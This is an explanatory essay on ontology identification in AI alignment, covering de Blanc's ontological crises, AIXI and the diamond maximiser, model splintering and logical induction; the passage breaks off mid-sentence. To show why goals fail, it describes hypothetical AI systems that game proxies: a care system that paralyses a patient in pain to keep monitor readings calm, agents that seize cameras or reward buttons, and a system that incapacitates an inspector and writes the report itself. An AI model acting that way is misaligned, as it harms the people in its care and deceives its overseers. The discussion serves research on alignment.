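# Ontology identification: whether an AI's concepts match human concepts when we give it goals

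## What it means to state a goal in an AI's own terms

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside an AI system's own model of the world, whatever corresponds to the concepts people use to state its goals. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. People state goals in words such as "pain" or "diamond" and judge the results by what those words mean to them, but the system chooses its actions by calculating over internal quantities, most of which nobody has labelled. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu call his paper the earliest write-up they know of.

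AI systems have since learned to talk fluently and in detail about pain, physics and promises. The problem may therefore have gone away, since we can tell a system what we want if it already understands what we mean. But that conclusion depends on several separate claims, which are easier to see in a concrete case. Suppose a hospital puts an AI care system in charge of one patient. The system reads the bedside monitors, runs the infusion pumps, chooses drugs and calls staff. Its instruction is to keep the patient free of pain.

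### Pain inside the model

To act on the instruction, the system needs a model of the world that predicts the results of each action it might take. The model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations it uses. A nurse's ontology includes patients, wounds, fear and pain. The care system's ontology may include the same things, or it may represent the ward differently, for instance as thousands of regularities linking pulse, drug levels and sounds in the room.

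A concept is what a person or system uses to sort cases under a heading such as "pain" and to draw inferences about them. A nurse's concept of pain lets her count both a burn and a migraine as pain, and expect either to ruin a patient's sleep. A representation is the internal state that encodes a concept or belief. In a neural network, it might be a pattern of activations, the numbers that the network's units pass to one another while it runs.

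Nothing on the ward measures pain itself. The International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain in 2020. *Don't tell me, show me*, a paper on how people with lived experience of pain reacted to the revision, gives the new definition as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. The notes to the definition add that pain is always personal and that nobody can infer it from activity in sensory neurons alone. For everyone except the patient, then, pain is a latent variable, which is a quantity in a model that we infer rather than observe directly. The textbook example is the bias of a coin, which we infer from a run of heads and tails.

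De Blanc's paper has a simple formal version of all this. A model has a finite set of hidden states. At each time step the agent takes an action $a$, the model moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s')$. The observation depends only on the state the model has just entered. A utility function $U$ gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility:

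$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

For the care system, $s$ would include whether the patient is in pain, and $o$ would be the monitor's display. The simplest goal sets $U = 1$ in every state where the patient has no pain and $U = 0$ in all other states. This goal is easy to write down if somebody knows which states are pain-free.

### Why a monitor reading will not do

Defining $U$ over $o$ is an obvious way around the difficulty. Everyone can read the monitor, and the set of possible readings stays the same however much the system's model changes. De Blanc acknowledges the second advantage and cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. But he finds the approach unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes.

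On real monitors, the proxy can stop matching what it is meant to measure. The bispectral index is a score from 0 to 100 that anaesthetists compute from brain waves to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* cites an experiment in which Messner and colleagues injected the muscle relaxant suxamethonium into three volunteers. Their scores fell as they would in someone losing consciousness under anaesthesia, although the volunteers were awake.

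The pilot study *EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia* measured a different score, the surgical pleth index, which uses the pulse to gauge the body's reaction to noxious stimuli. The researchers gave anaesthetised patients bursts of strong electrical stimulation. The mean score rose from 14 to 18 in seven stimulations without a muscle relaxant, and from 25 to 26 in ten under full muscle block. These are too few stimulations to establish that the relaxant suppressed the score's response, and because the patients were anaesthetised, the score was tracking a bodily reaction rather than felt pain. But a system that maximised calm readings could exploit an effect like this by giving a muscle relaxant instead of relieving pain.

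Suppose a patient is in pain, and the care system can give either a painkiller or a muscle relaxant. The painkiller ends the pain with probability 0.9. The monitor shows "calm" for 95% of patients without pain and for 20% of patients in pain. The relaxant doesn't reduce the pain, but it blocks the reaction that the monitor detects, so the monitor shows "calm" with probability 0.98. If the goal is a calm reading, the painkiller scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875 and the relaxant scores 0.98, so the system paralyses a patient who is still in pain. If the goal is the absence of pain, the painkiller scores 0.9 and the relaxant 0. Both calculations use the same model and predictions, and differ only in which variable the utility depends on.

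Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, illustrates the general case with an agent that should put an apricot on a plate and gets a reward when a human observer presses a button. This fails if the agent can make fake apricots that fool the observer, take over the physical button, change how a button press turns into a signal, or seize the signal channel. Each failure has a counterpart on the ward, from a patient who merely looks comfortable to a number that the software writes onto its own display.

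The entry also sketches an untested toy problem that shows when the failure would occur. Latent variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ describe the environment, and the designers want $E_1$ to be 1. During training they confine the agent's actions to a narrow range, within which $E_{m+1}, \ldots, E_n$ stay at zero and the reward equals $E_1$. For example, if the care system can only adjust doses of approved painkillers, it can produce a calm reading only by relieving pain. Later the designers lift the restriction. Some of the variables that stayed at zero can now change, and some of their settings produce the reward more easily than $E_1$ does. The Arbital entry predicts that ordinary training methods will yield an agent that earns its reward through $E_1$ at first and then switches to these easier settings. The open challenge is to build an agent that keeps working for $E_1$ and uses its wider range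 of actions to do so more effectively.

Adding sensors only postpones the problem, because a capable system may also learn to influence a second device that watches for tampering with the first. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't rely on them. They doubt that the method would work against sophisticated plans, and they think it is bad to have to keep installing more equipment to protect against one's own AI. They count human inspectors as sensors too, and say that in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

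A patient's report is a better guide to pain than any device, and according to the notes to the 2020 definition of pain, clinicians should respect it. But "the patient reports no pain" cannot serve as the goal, because a system could satisfy it by leaving the patient unable to report anything. Such a patient might still be in pain. *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, a clinical review, quotes another note to the definition, which states that inability to communicate does not rule out pain.

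So the goal has to refer to something the system infers, the cause of the readings rather than the readings themselves. Taylor and co-authors (2016) include this in a list of eight research topics as "generalizable environmental goals", meaning goals about the state of the environment rather than sensory data. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes what would be a fairly clear demonstration of success. In it, an algorithm could learn concepts at any level of its causal model, including raw sense data, and could fool its own senses if it tried, but would pursue only the goal about the outside cause.

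### Writing a definition, or naming a concept

One way to attach a utility function to an inferred quantity, such as pain, is to write a definition by hand. A programmer looks at the model, decides which of its states are states of pain, and assigns utilities to them. De Blanc observes that this works only if the programmer can understand the ontology. Programmers normally understand an ontology they designed, but may well not understand one the system learned from experience.

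Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two obstacles to a hand-written definition. We may not know what the thing ultimately consists of ("unknown substrate"), or we may know this but not where the agent's model represents it ("unknown representation"). The entry's example is a machine for making diamond. Its author chose that goal because the definition looked so precise, yet both obstacles arise even there. Both are harder to overcome for pain. Nobody can yet list the physical conditions that make a brain state painful. A programmer who settled for a stand-in, such as firing above some threshold in certain nerve fibres, would be inferring pain from nerve activity alone, which the notes to the 2020 definition forbid. Even with a complete neurological theory of pain, we would still need to find out which of a network's activations represent its estimate that a patient is in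 pain.

The other way is to refer to a concept that the system has already learned. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, draws a comparison with recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write a formal criterion for "cat", but a programmer can specify the concept indirectly by training a recogniser on examples. Similarly, the designers of the care system would leave pain undefined and refer to the system's own concept of it. They might use the word "pain" if the system has learned language, show it labelled cases, or find its internal representation of pain and connect the goal to that.

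The reference has to pick out the right concept, but it need not settle every philosophical question about pain. In Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, where the similar task is handing somebody a strawberry, the concept only has to separate real strawberries from plastic ones and safe ones from poisonous ones, well enough for the job. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, notes that labelled examples come out of a causal chain. On the ward, an injury might cause pain, which makes the patient grimace, which leads a nurse to judge that the patient is in pain and press a button that records the label "in pain". The designers mean the concept "pain", but a learner could fit the same labels with "whatever makes the nurse think of pain" or "whatever gets the button pressed".

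When programmers write a goal's definition by hand, they supply its content, and any mistake in it is theirs. If they instead name a concept the system has learned, they supply only a pointer, and the content is whatever the system learned. A critic commenting on Arbital's entry on the problem calls the hand-written route an obvious dead end, and argues that whatever mechanism taught the system a term can keep interpreting it as the system's model of physics changes.

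### Two uses of the phrase

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the Arbital account, uses "ontology identification" broadly. The term covers tying a goal to the intended facts in the world when the designers know neither the true physics nor the form of the agent's model, and keeping it tied when the model changes. It also includes hard borderline cases, where redefining a concept in new terms amounts to deciding what to value.

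The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center is about getting a trained model to report what it has inferred. They use "ontology identification" for the special case in which the model works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one, so that the main challenge is to find the correspondence. They say they mean roughly what earlier writers meant by the term, but they restrict themselves to plain questions, such as whether somebody has tampered with a sensor. They were unsure whether ontology identification, defined this way, made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. On the ward, their version would cover a patient who is obviously in agony while the monitor shows normal readings, whereas the question of whether a reflex under light anaesthesia counts as pain would fall under Yudkowsky's version.

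### The five-step argument

The case for optimism relies on naming. It has five steps, and its conclusion depends on all of them.

1. A sufficiently capable system models the world, people and mathematics well enough to predict them. If the care system can foretell that a motionless patient will scream when the relaxant wears off, it must be keeping track of something that the monitor does not show. Christiano and colleagues reason in this way about a model that correctly predicts the output of a camera after someone has tampered with it.

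2. That model contains concepts matching ours. Something in it goes up with injury, comes down with morphine and accounts for groans and lost sleep, and this something sorts cases much as the nurse's concept of pain does. Arbital describes a hope of the same kind for diamond: given a suitable modelling language, the simplest model that fits the data would already include it as a category.

3. We can find or name those concepts from outside. The word "pain", a set of examples or a search through the activations picks out the system's concept of pain, and not its concept of what nurses believe.

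4. Training can make the system pursue the concept we named. This is a claim about what drives the system's choices, over and above what it can work out. As Soares puts it, a system clever enough to figure out what its makers intended is not thereby compelled to act on it.

5. The match is close enough to hold in new cases and under strong optimisation, that is, when the system searches a vast range of plans for the one that scores highest. The care system may come upon drugs, nerve blocks and altered states of consciousness that no nurse has ever had to classify, and its verdicts on them must still be ones we would accept.

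If an AI's concepts match ours, a goal stated in those concepts will be what we meant. A hospital could tell an AI system to "keep the patient free of pain" without first defining pain, and the system would have no reason to keep the monitor quiet instead of making the patient comfortable.

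## When an AI's model of the world changes under its goal

Suppose the care system's designers have found the variable in its model that represents the patient's pain, and have defined its goal in terms of that variable. The system later replaces its model with one that predicts events on the ward better but has no variable for pain. The new model might instead track how strong a sensation is separately from how much it bothers the patient. The goal still refers to the old variable, so the system cannot use the goal to score plans in the new model.

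De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function is defined over the states of its old model, so when the agent adopts a new model, the function has no definite value on the new states until something translates it. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is about atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. An agent with a fixed ontology would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thinks such an agent could not be very powerful.

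### Translating the goal

De Blanc's method applies to the finite models of hidden states described in the previous section. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. He leaves the utility function $U$ as it is and looks for a function $\phi$ that translates new states into old ones. The utility of a new state $s'$ is then

$$U_1(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s).$$

The function is stochastic, meaning it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If a new state resembles two old ones equally, its utility is the average of theirs.

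De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels the programmers gave the states. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match them state for state, and if they nearly do, it should come close to such a match. To make this measurable, he adds a function in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Together, the two functions should let each model simulate the other as well as possible. For example, we can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old model's rule for that action, and translating the answer back. This prediction should be close to the one the new model makes directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

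He measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that happen under $p$. It is infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For somebody who thinks a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51.

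Let the matrix $T^x$ hold a model's transition probabilities under action $x$, and let $A$ hold the probabilities of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution, and the divergence between two matrices is the sum over their columns. The method chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

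The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words rather than his printed formula. The formula has an extra factor in each of these terms, and matrices of these sizes cannot in general be multiplied that way.

### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks it should obviously still go to the right end, though he allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

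His program searched by hill-climbing: it started from random values and kept making small improvements until none helped. Different starts led to different answers. The best of ten runs translated the new squares as follows:

| New square | Old square it translates to | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 |
| Third (middle) | Second with probability 0.503, third with probability 0.496 | 0 |
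| Fourth | Third | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) | 1 |

The middle square splits about evenly between the two old inner squares, and each of the other squares translates to a single old square. Only the fifth square has a utility above zero, so the agent still goes to the right end.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. In the old model, only the last square gives the agent that observation, so translating the fifth square any other way would increase the divergence. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to reach the second of the four squares. The same translation would give the second of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although nobody had decided that the middle square should have that value.

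De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds fairly well for the old model, where each inner square comes back as itself with probability about 0.85. But in the new model, the middle square does so with probability only 0.276, and usually comes back as one of its neighbours.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{30}$ states, and $\phi$ has to translate every one. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. De Blanc leaves open what to do when they change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He would also like to drop the distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. One could then write a single model,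 give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise them to the rest.

In practice, he imagines that programmers would specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. But this protects the agent only against changes that somebody foresaw.

The corridor is also a mild case. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the problem is several problems of different difficulty. Sometimes a model becomes more or less detailed while describing the same environment, as when the corridor gains a square. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu also discusses goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding a sister who never existed. De Blanc's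 map would return an answer even then, because $\phi$ has to translate every new state into some mixture of old ones. The only sign of a problem would be a large divergence remaining after the search.

### Looking for diamond inside AIXI

De Blanc's agent starts with a model that its programmers understand, but the diamond maximiser in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry has to find its goal in models that nobody wrote. Its goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. To set other difficulties aside, Yudkowsky gives the agent unlimited computing power and a processor separate from the rest of the world, and assumes that it meets no other agents like itself.

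He begins with AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises its reward signal, because it has unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its observations and rewards from its actions. AIXI gives more weight to simpler programs, discards those that predict wrongly, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$.

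The designers know what a program's outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the bits coming from, say, AIXI's webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A successful program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but in an unknown format, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds that an arbitrary program represents. Yudkowsky imagines a program that predicts well because it simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the next bit. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts, and this would succeed only if the civilisation had already calculated how much diamond there is in AIXI's world.

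AIXI can therefore maximise only functions of its own input. If its designers rewarded it for seeing pictures of diamonds, it would have a reason to seize the webcam and show itself those pictures.

Recent work gives AIXI a wider choice of goals but doesn't remove this obstacle. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories, which are sequences of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy then exists. Continuity means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility as precisely as we like. This excludes goals such as a single prize of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at time $t$, where waiting one more step is always better.

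But a history can only contain observations of diamonds, not the diamonds themselves. Designers could try to score each history by how much diamond it indicates, and since histories include actions, they could ignore pictures that appear after the agent has tampered with the webcam. To do this, however, they would need their own model of how every possible history relates to the amount of diamond in the world, and any mistake in that model would become a mistake in the goal.

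### An agent that believes only in atoms

An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the designers can read. Suppose they know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they build an agent that Yudkowsky calls AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. In every simulation, each carbon atom appears as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. Yudkowsky supposes that the simulated physics reproduces everything observed so far, and that the agent can work out from any simulated universe what its webcam would show.

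Later the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. The sensible conclusion is that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. AIXI-atomic can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. Its simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. So the agent tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would then do in our universe.

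He describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about *fundamental* carbon, and he means this exactly. Consider a second agent that believes in both kinds of universe but gives the same utility $c$ to every universe without fundamental atoms. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to atomic universes, and let $V(a)$ be the expected amount of diamond if it takes action $a$ in one of them. AIXI-atomic ranks actions by $V(a)$. The second agent ranks them by

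$$p\,V(a) + (1 - p)\,c.$$

No action changes the universe's physics, so $p$ and $c$ are the same for every action. The two agents therefore rank actions identically, even if $p$ is one in a billion. An agent that cannot conceive of diamonds made from nuclei acts the same way as one that can but doesn't care about them.

### Rebinding, and models with several levels

We wanted AIXI-atomic to redefine "carbon atom" in terms of nuclei, so that its old utility function would apply to its new model. This is called rebinding, and according to the Arbital entry, nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate for very small models, since it would pair each arrangement of nuclei with the arrangement of classical atoms that behaves most like it. But similar behaviour does not settle what should count as diamond, for instance whether carbon-14 qualifies.

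An agent would also probably need to rebind its goal before it discovered any new physics. A realistic agent cannot represent the world atom by atom, so it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. Yudkowsky expects such an agent to find a more efficient way of representing diamond long before it finds out what quarks consist of, and the new representation would require rebinding its goal. The care system could likewise lose its variable for pain in a routine update, without learning anything new about neurons.

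*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, connects ontological crises to high-level models. The world is bigger than the agent, so the agent needs high-level models of things like tables and chairs. Ontological crises are an especially interesting case because the objects we value turn out to be missing from the "better" models.

Yudkowsky knew of no way to do probability theory over models with several levels, even with unlimited computing power. He suggested starting with two levels, perhaps using half adders, which are simple circuits that add two binary digits. The agent should work out the lower level only where it needs to. It should also learn from evidence how the levels fit together, since a single hand-built pair of levels would not show that the method generalises.

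### Hypotheses in a language we can read

AIXI's hypotheses can describe any computable world, but nobody can read them. AIXI-atomic uses readable hypotheses, none of which describes the real world. Yudkowsky proposes looking for a language between these extremes, in which any computable sequence of observations can be explained but not every program counts as an explanation. He calls a probability distribution over hypotheses in such a language a "transparent prior".

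One example, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic, is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their causal influences that repeats at each time step. He believes, though he has no citation, that these networks can represent any computer with bounded memory. Because they represent causes explicitly, a goal could refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond", which has no general meaning inside an arbitrary program. The proposal would still fail if the simplest network that fitted the evidence simulated another program and the diamonds were represented inside that program.

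With a richer language, which also sorts objects into categories by similarity, the best hypothesis might already include diamond as a category. The designers would still have to find that category, which Yudkowsky calls "Category #803,844" to make this point. They could inspect the model by hand, but they might have to repeat this after every change of ontology. A program that searches for things matching a structural description would be more durable. To find carbon, it might look for things made of six each of three kinds of part, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The category's number could then change without breaking the goal, provided the designers had correctly guessed how the language would represent carbon.

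Programmers could also identify diamond to the AI as the cause of labelled pictures. Yudkowsky attaches a security warning to this method, which he credits to Christiano. If the AI can reason about distant superintelligences, those superintelligences could simulate many copies of it and so affect what the AI considers the most probable cause of its observations.

An agent can ask its programmers about ambiguous matches only if it can first find the programmers in its new model. If the goal defines programmers as consisting of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent has the same problem with "programmer" that it had with "diamond".

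### Does a shared ontology remove the problem?

A sceptic can reply that a well-designed agent never has an ontological crisis. If its designers write its prior and its goal in the same ontology, every hypothesis it can consider is already in that ontology, and learning only shifts probability between hypotheses. Surprising evidence may confuse the agent or lead it to build an odd explanation from its existing concepts, but its utility function still applies without translation. On this view, de Blanc's agent has a crisis only because something makes it replace one model with another.

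The reply is right that the agent's goal stays well defined, but a well-defined goal can still be about the wrong thing. AIXI-atomic's goal stays well defined even after the quantum experiments, yet it still pursues diamond in a universe that doesn't exist. The designers could avoid this by making the shared ontology broad enough to include the truth, as AIXI's is, but then they couldn't find diamond in it to write the goal. So the reply works only for a language that is both broad enough and readable, which is what the transparent prior was supposed to provide.

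The critic who called the hand-written route a dead end objects instead that diamond is such a simple example that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. The critic proposes that the mechanism that taught the system the term should keep interpreting it. Learned concepts may well survive ordinary scientific progress that way, but that doesn't show that the utility function will go on using the revised concept. The critic agrees that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a genuine problem.

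### Later formal attempts

Translating between ontologies is much easier when people supply a map from one to the other. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) describes a way to use such a map to transfer a robot's plan between domains, such as a kitchen and a simple world of blocks. The map can turn several kinds of kitchen object into "block". Some detail is lost when the target domain is simpler, which is acceptable if the robot only needs the sequence of stacking actions. If nobody can define a map, the plan doesn't transfer reliably. The method transfers plans rather than utilities, and people still have to find the map, which was de Blanc's main difficulty.

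Stuart Armstrong has worked on what to do when more than one map looks reasonable, a problem he calls model splintering. A goal splinters when several natural ways of extending it agree on everything in the old model but disagree in the new one. In de Blanc's corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same square until the fifth square appears. An agent that notices the split could act cautiously or ask a human, whereas de Blanc's method chooses the best fit. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes in an agent's situation.

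Armstrong tried to express this in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a critique by a category theorist, finds that the formalism doesn't settle which transformations count as legitimate maps, so it gives no solid basis for further results. In his slides, Armstrong lists among the formalism's weaknesses that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

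*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is the most ambitious attempt, and uses a single ontology for every goal. It describes an agent whose hypotheses can each have their own set of physical states. Each hypothesis also includes beliefs about what computer programs output, and an operation called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe is in effect running. The agent's goal depends only on those programs and their outputs, so it doesn't refer to atoms or quantum fields and still applies when the agent's theory of physics changes. Kosoy explains in the comments that the theory solves ontology identification by taking this ontology to be the correct one, and that it includes techniques for translating other ontologies into it. To give the agent a goal about pain, designers would have to specify which computations amount to a patient in pain.

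In the original version, the agent also could never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, and Kosoy regarded this restriction as the strongest objection to that version. It meant that the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome. Roughly speaking, adding a patient in agony to the world could not make it worse, which rules out the most natural form of the care system's goal. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the restriction.

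## Whether an AI shares our grasp of logic and mathematics

If an AI's concepts match ours anywhere, they should match in mathematics. New physics can lead an agent to abandon its concept of temperature or carbon, but no experiment will make it abandon the number 7. We can also explain what a prime number is without pointing at anything in the physical world, and a few axioms can replace thousands of labelled examples.

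Machines can also check mathematical work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for such proofs, and its kernel, a small piece of code, applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Finite computations leave even less room for disagreement, because a program that stops has only one correct output.

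Grasping logic and mathematics can mean several things. It can mean being able to derive theorems from axioms, or knowing which statements are true, even where no proof settles them. It can also mean holding sensible degrees of belief in unproved statements, just as a mathematician might bet heavily on a conjecture. A system could have any of these abilities without the others.

### Truth beyond proof

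Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has rules for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the rule that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, a chapter of an online book, points out that a program can always decide whether a text is a valid proof, but cannot always decide whether a statement has one. Some weaker theories do not have this limit, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication.

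Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in it. For any such theory, he constructed a sentence $G$ which amounts to "$G$ has no proof in this theory". If the theory proved $G$, it would also prove that $G$ has a proof, because basic arithmetic is enough to carry out the finite check of a proof. That would contradict $G$. A consistent theory therefore doesn't prove $G$, which makes $G$ true. Adding $G$ as an axiom produces a new theory with its own unprovable sentence. Gödel also showed that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency.

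The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that people can see the truth of $G$ and machines cannot. The usual reply is that we can see it only if we know that the theory is consistent. Given that assumption, a machine can also conclude $G$, since Peano arithmetic itself proves that $G$ holds if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The axioms also don't determine what the numbers are. We can add a name $c$ to Peano arithmetic, along with the infinite list of axioms $c > 0$, $c > 1$, $c > 2$ and so on. A proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these new axioms, and those are all true if $c$ is a large enough ordinary number. The extended theory is therefore consistent. Every consistent theory of this kind has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms are true. This model, which logicians call non-standard, contains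 0, 1, 2 and the rest, but also a number larger than all of them. The same argument works even if we add every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic to the axioms.

Suppose an AI's concept of number fitted a non-standard model. It would still agree with us about every finite computation, because Peano arithmetic proves the result of any program that stops, and its theorems hold in all its models. But the AI might believe that some program stops when, by our standards, it runs forever. Some non-standard models contain a "proof" that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, whose length is a non-standard number.

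Second-order logic appears to solve this. Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, so its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers, and its induction covers only properties that a formula can express. Second-order induction covers every set of numbers, including the set of exactly those we can reach from zero in finitely many steps. That set contains zero, and if it contains a number, it also contains the next one. By induction it therefore contains every number, which rules out non-standard numbers. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all structures satisfying the second-order axioms have the same form.

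Critics object that the argument relies on the phrase "every set", which also needs an interpretation. If it covers only some of the sets, non-standard models are possible again. Defenders reply that we understand the phrase perfectly well, but no list of inference rules captures that understanding completely. We can't program this understanding into a machine as rules or confirm that another person has it. Quine and Putnam raised related doubts about what words refer to in general.

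Charles Parsons offers a more useful approach in *The Uniqueness of the Natural Numbers* (1990). Suppose two speakers each accept induction for any property they come to understand, including properties stated in the other's vocabulary. They can pair their zeros and then, whenever two numbers are paired, pair the numbers that come next. Induction shows that this pairing includes every number on both sides. Even if both speakers were using the same non-standard numbers, as a sceptic may suggest, a person and an AI would still share a concept, which is all we need here.

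### Degrees of belief in unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it cannot represent uncertainty about a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the logical induction criterion through a market. A share in a sentence $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's belief in $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The criterion is roughly that no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time should earn unbounded profits from the market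 while risking only a finite amount. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

Suppose the reasoner prices each share in "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, and about one in ten of these digits is a 7. A trader who keeps selling at that price will profit without limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must lower its price. It can learn such patterns before computing the digits. In the limit, its beliefs are also coherent, so if $\phi$ implies $\psi$, it gives $\psi$ at least as high a probability as $\phi$.

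An undecidable sentence is one that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than \$1 altogether on an ever larger number of shares. Each share might still be worth \$1, because the sentence is never disproved. Under the criterion, this is unbounded profit at finite risk, so the price cannot fall to zero. The same strategy applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price cannot rise to \$1 either. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that only predicts which sentences will have proofs, where an unprovable sentence would be worthless.

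If such a reasoner starts from Peano arithmetic, it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It learns to expect that no proof of a thousand symbols, or a million, will reach a contradiction, because each of those claims can be checked in a finite number of steps. But it keeps some of its probability on theories that are true only of non-standard numbers. The criterion doesn't fix how much, so two reasoners can both meet it and settle on different probabilities for the same undecidable sentence. Meeting the criterion keeps their uncertainty orderly but doesn't give them a way to find out whether the sentence is true.

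### Plus and quus

All these ways of grasping mathematics assume that a reasoner follows one rule and not another. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asks what that could consist in. Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57. "Quus" is the function

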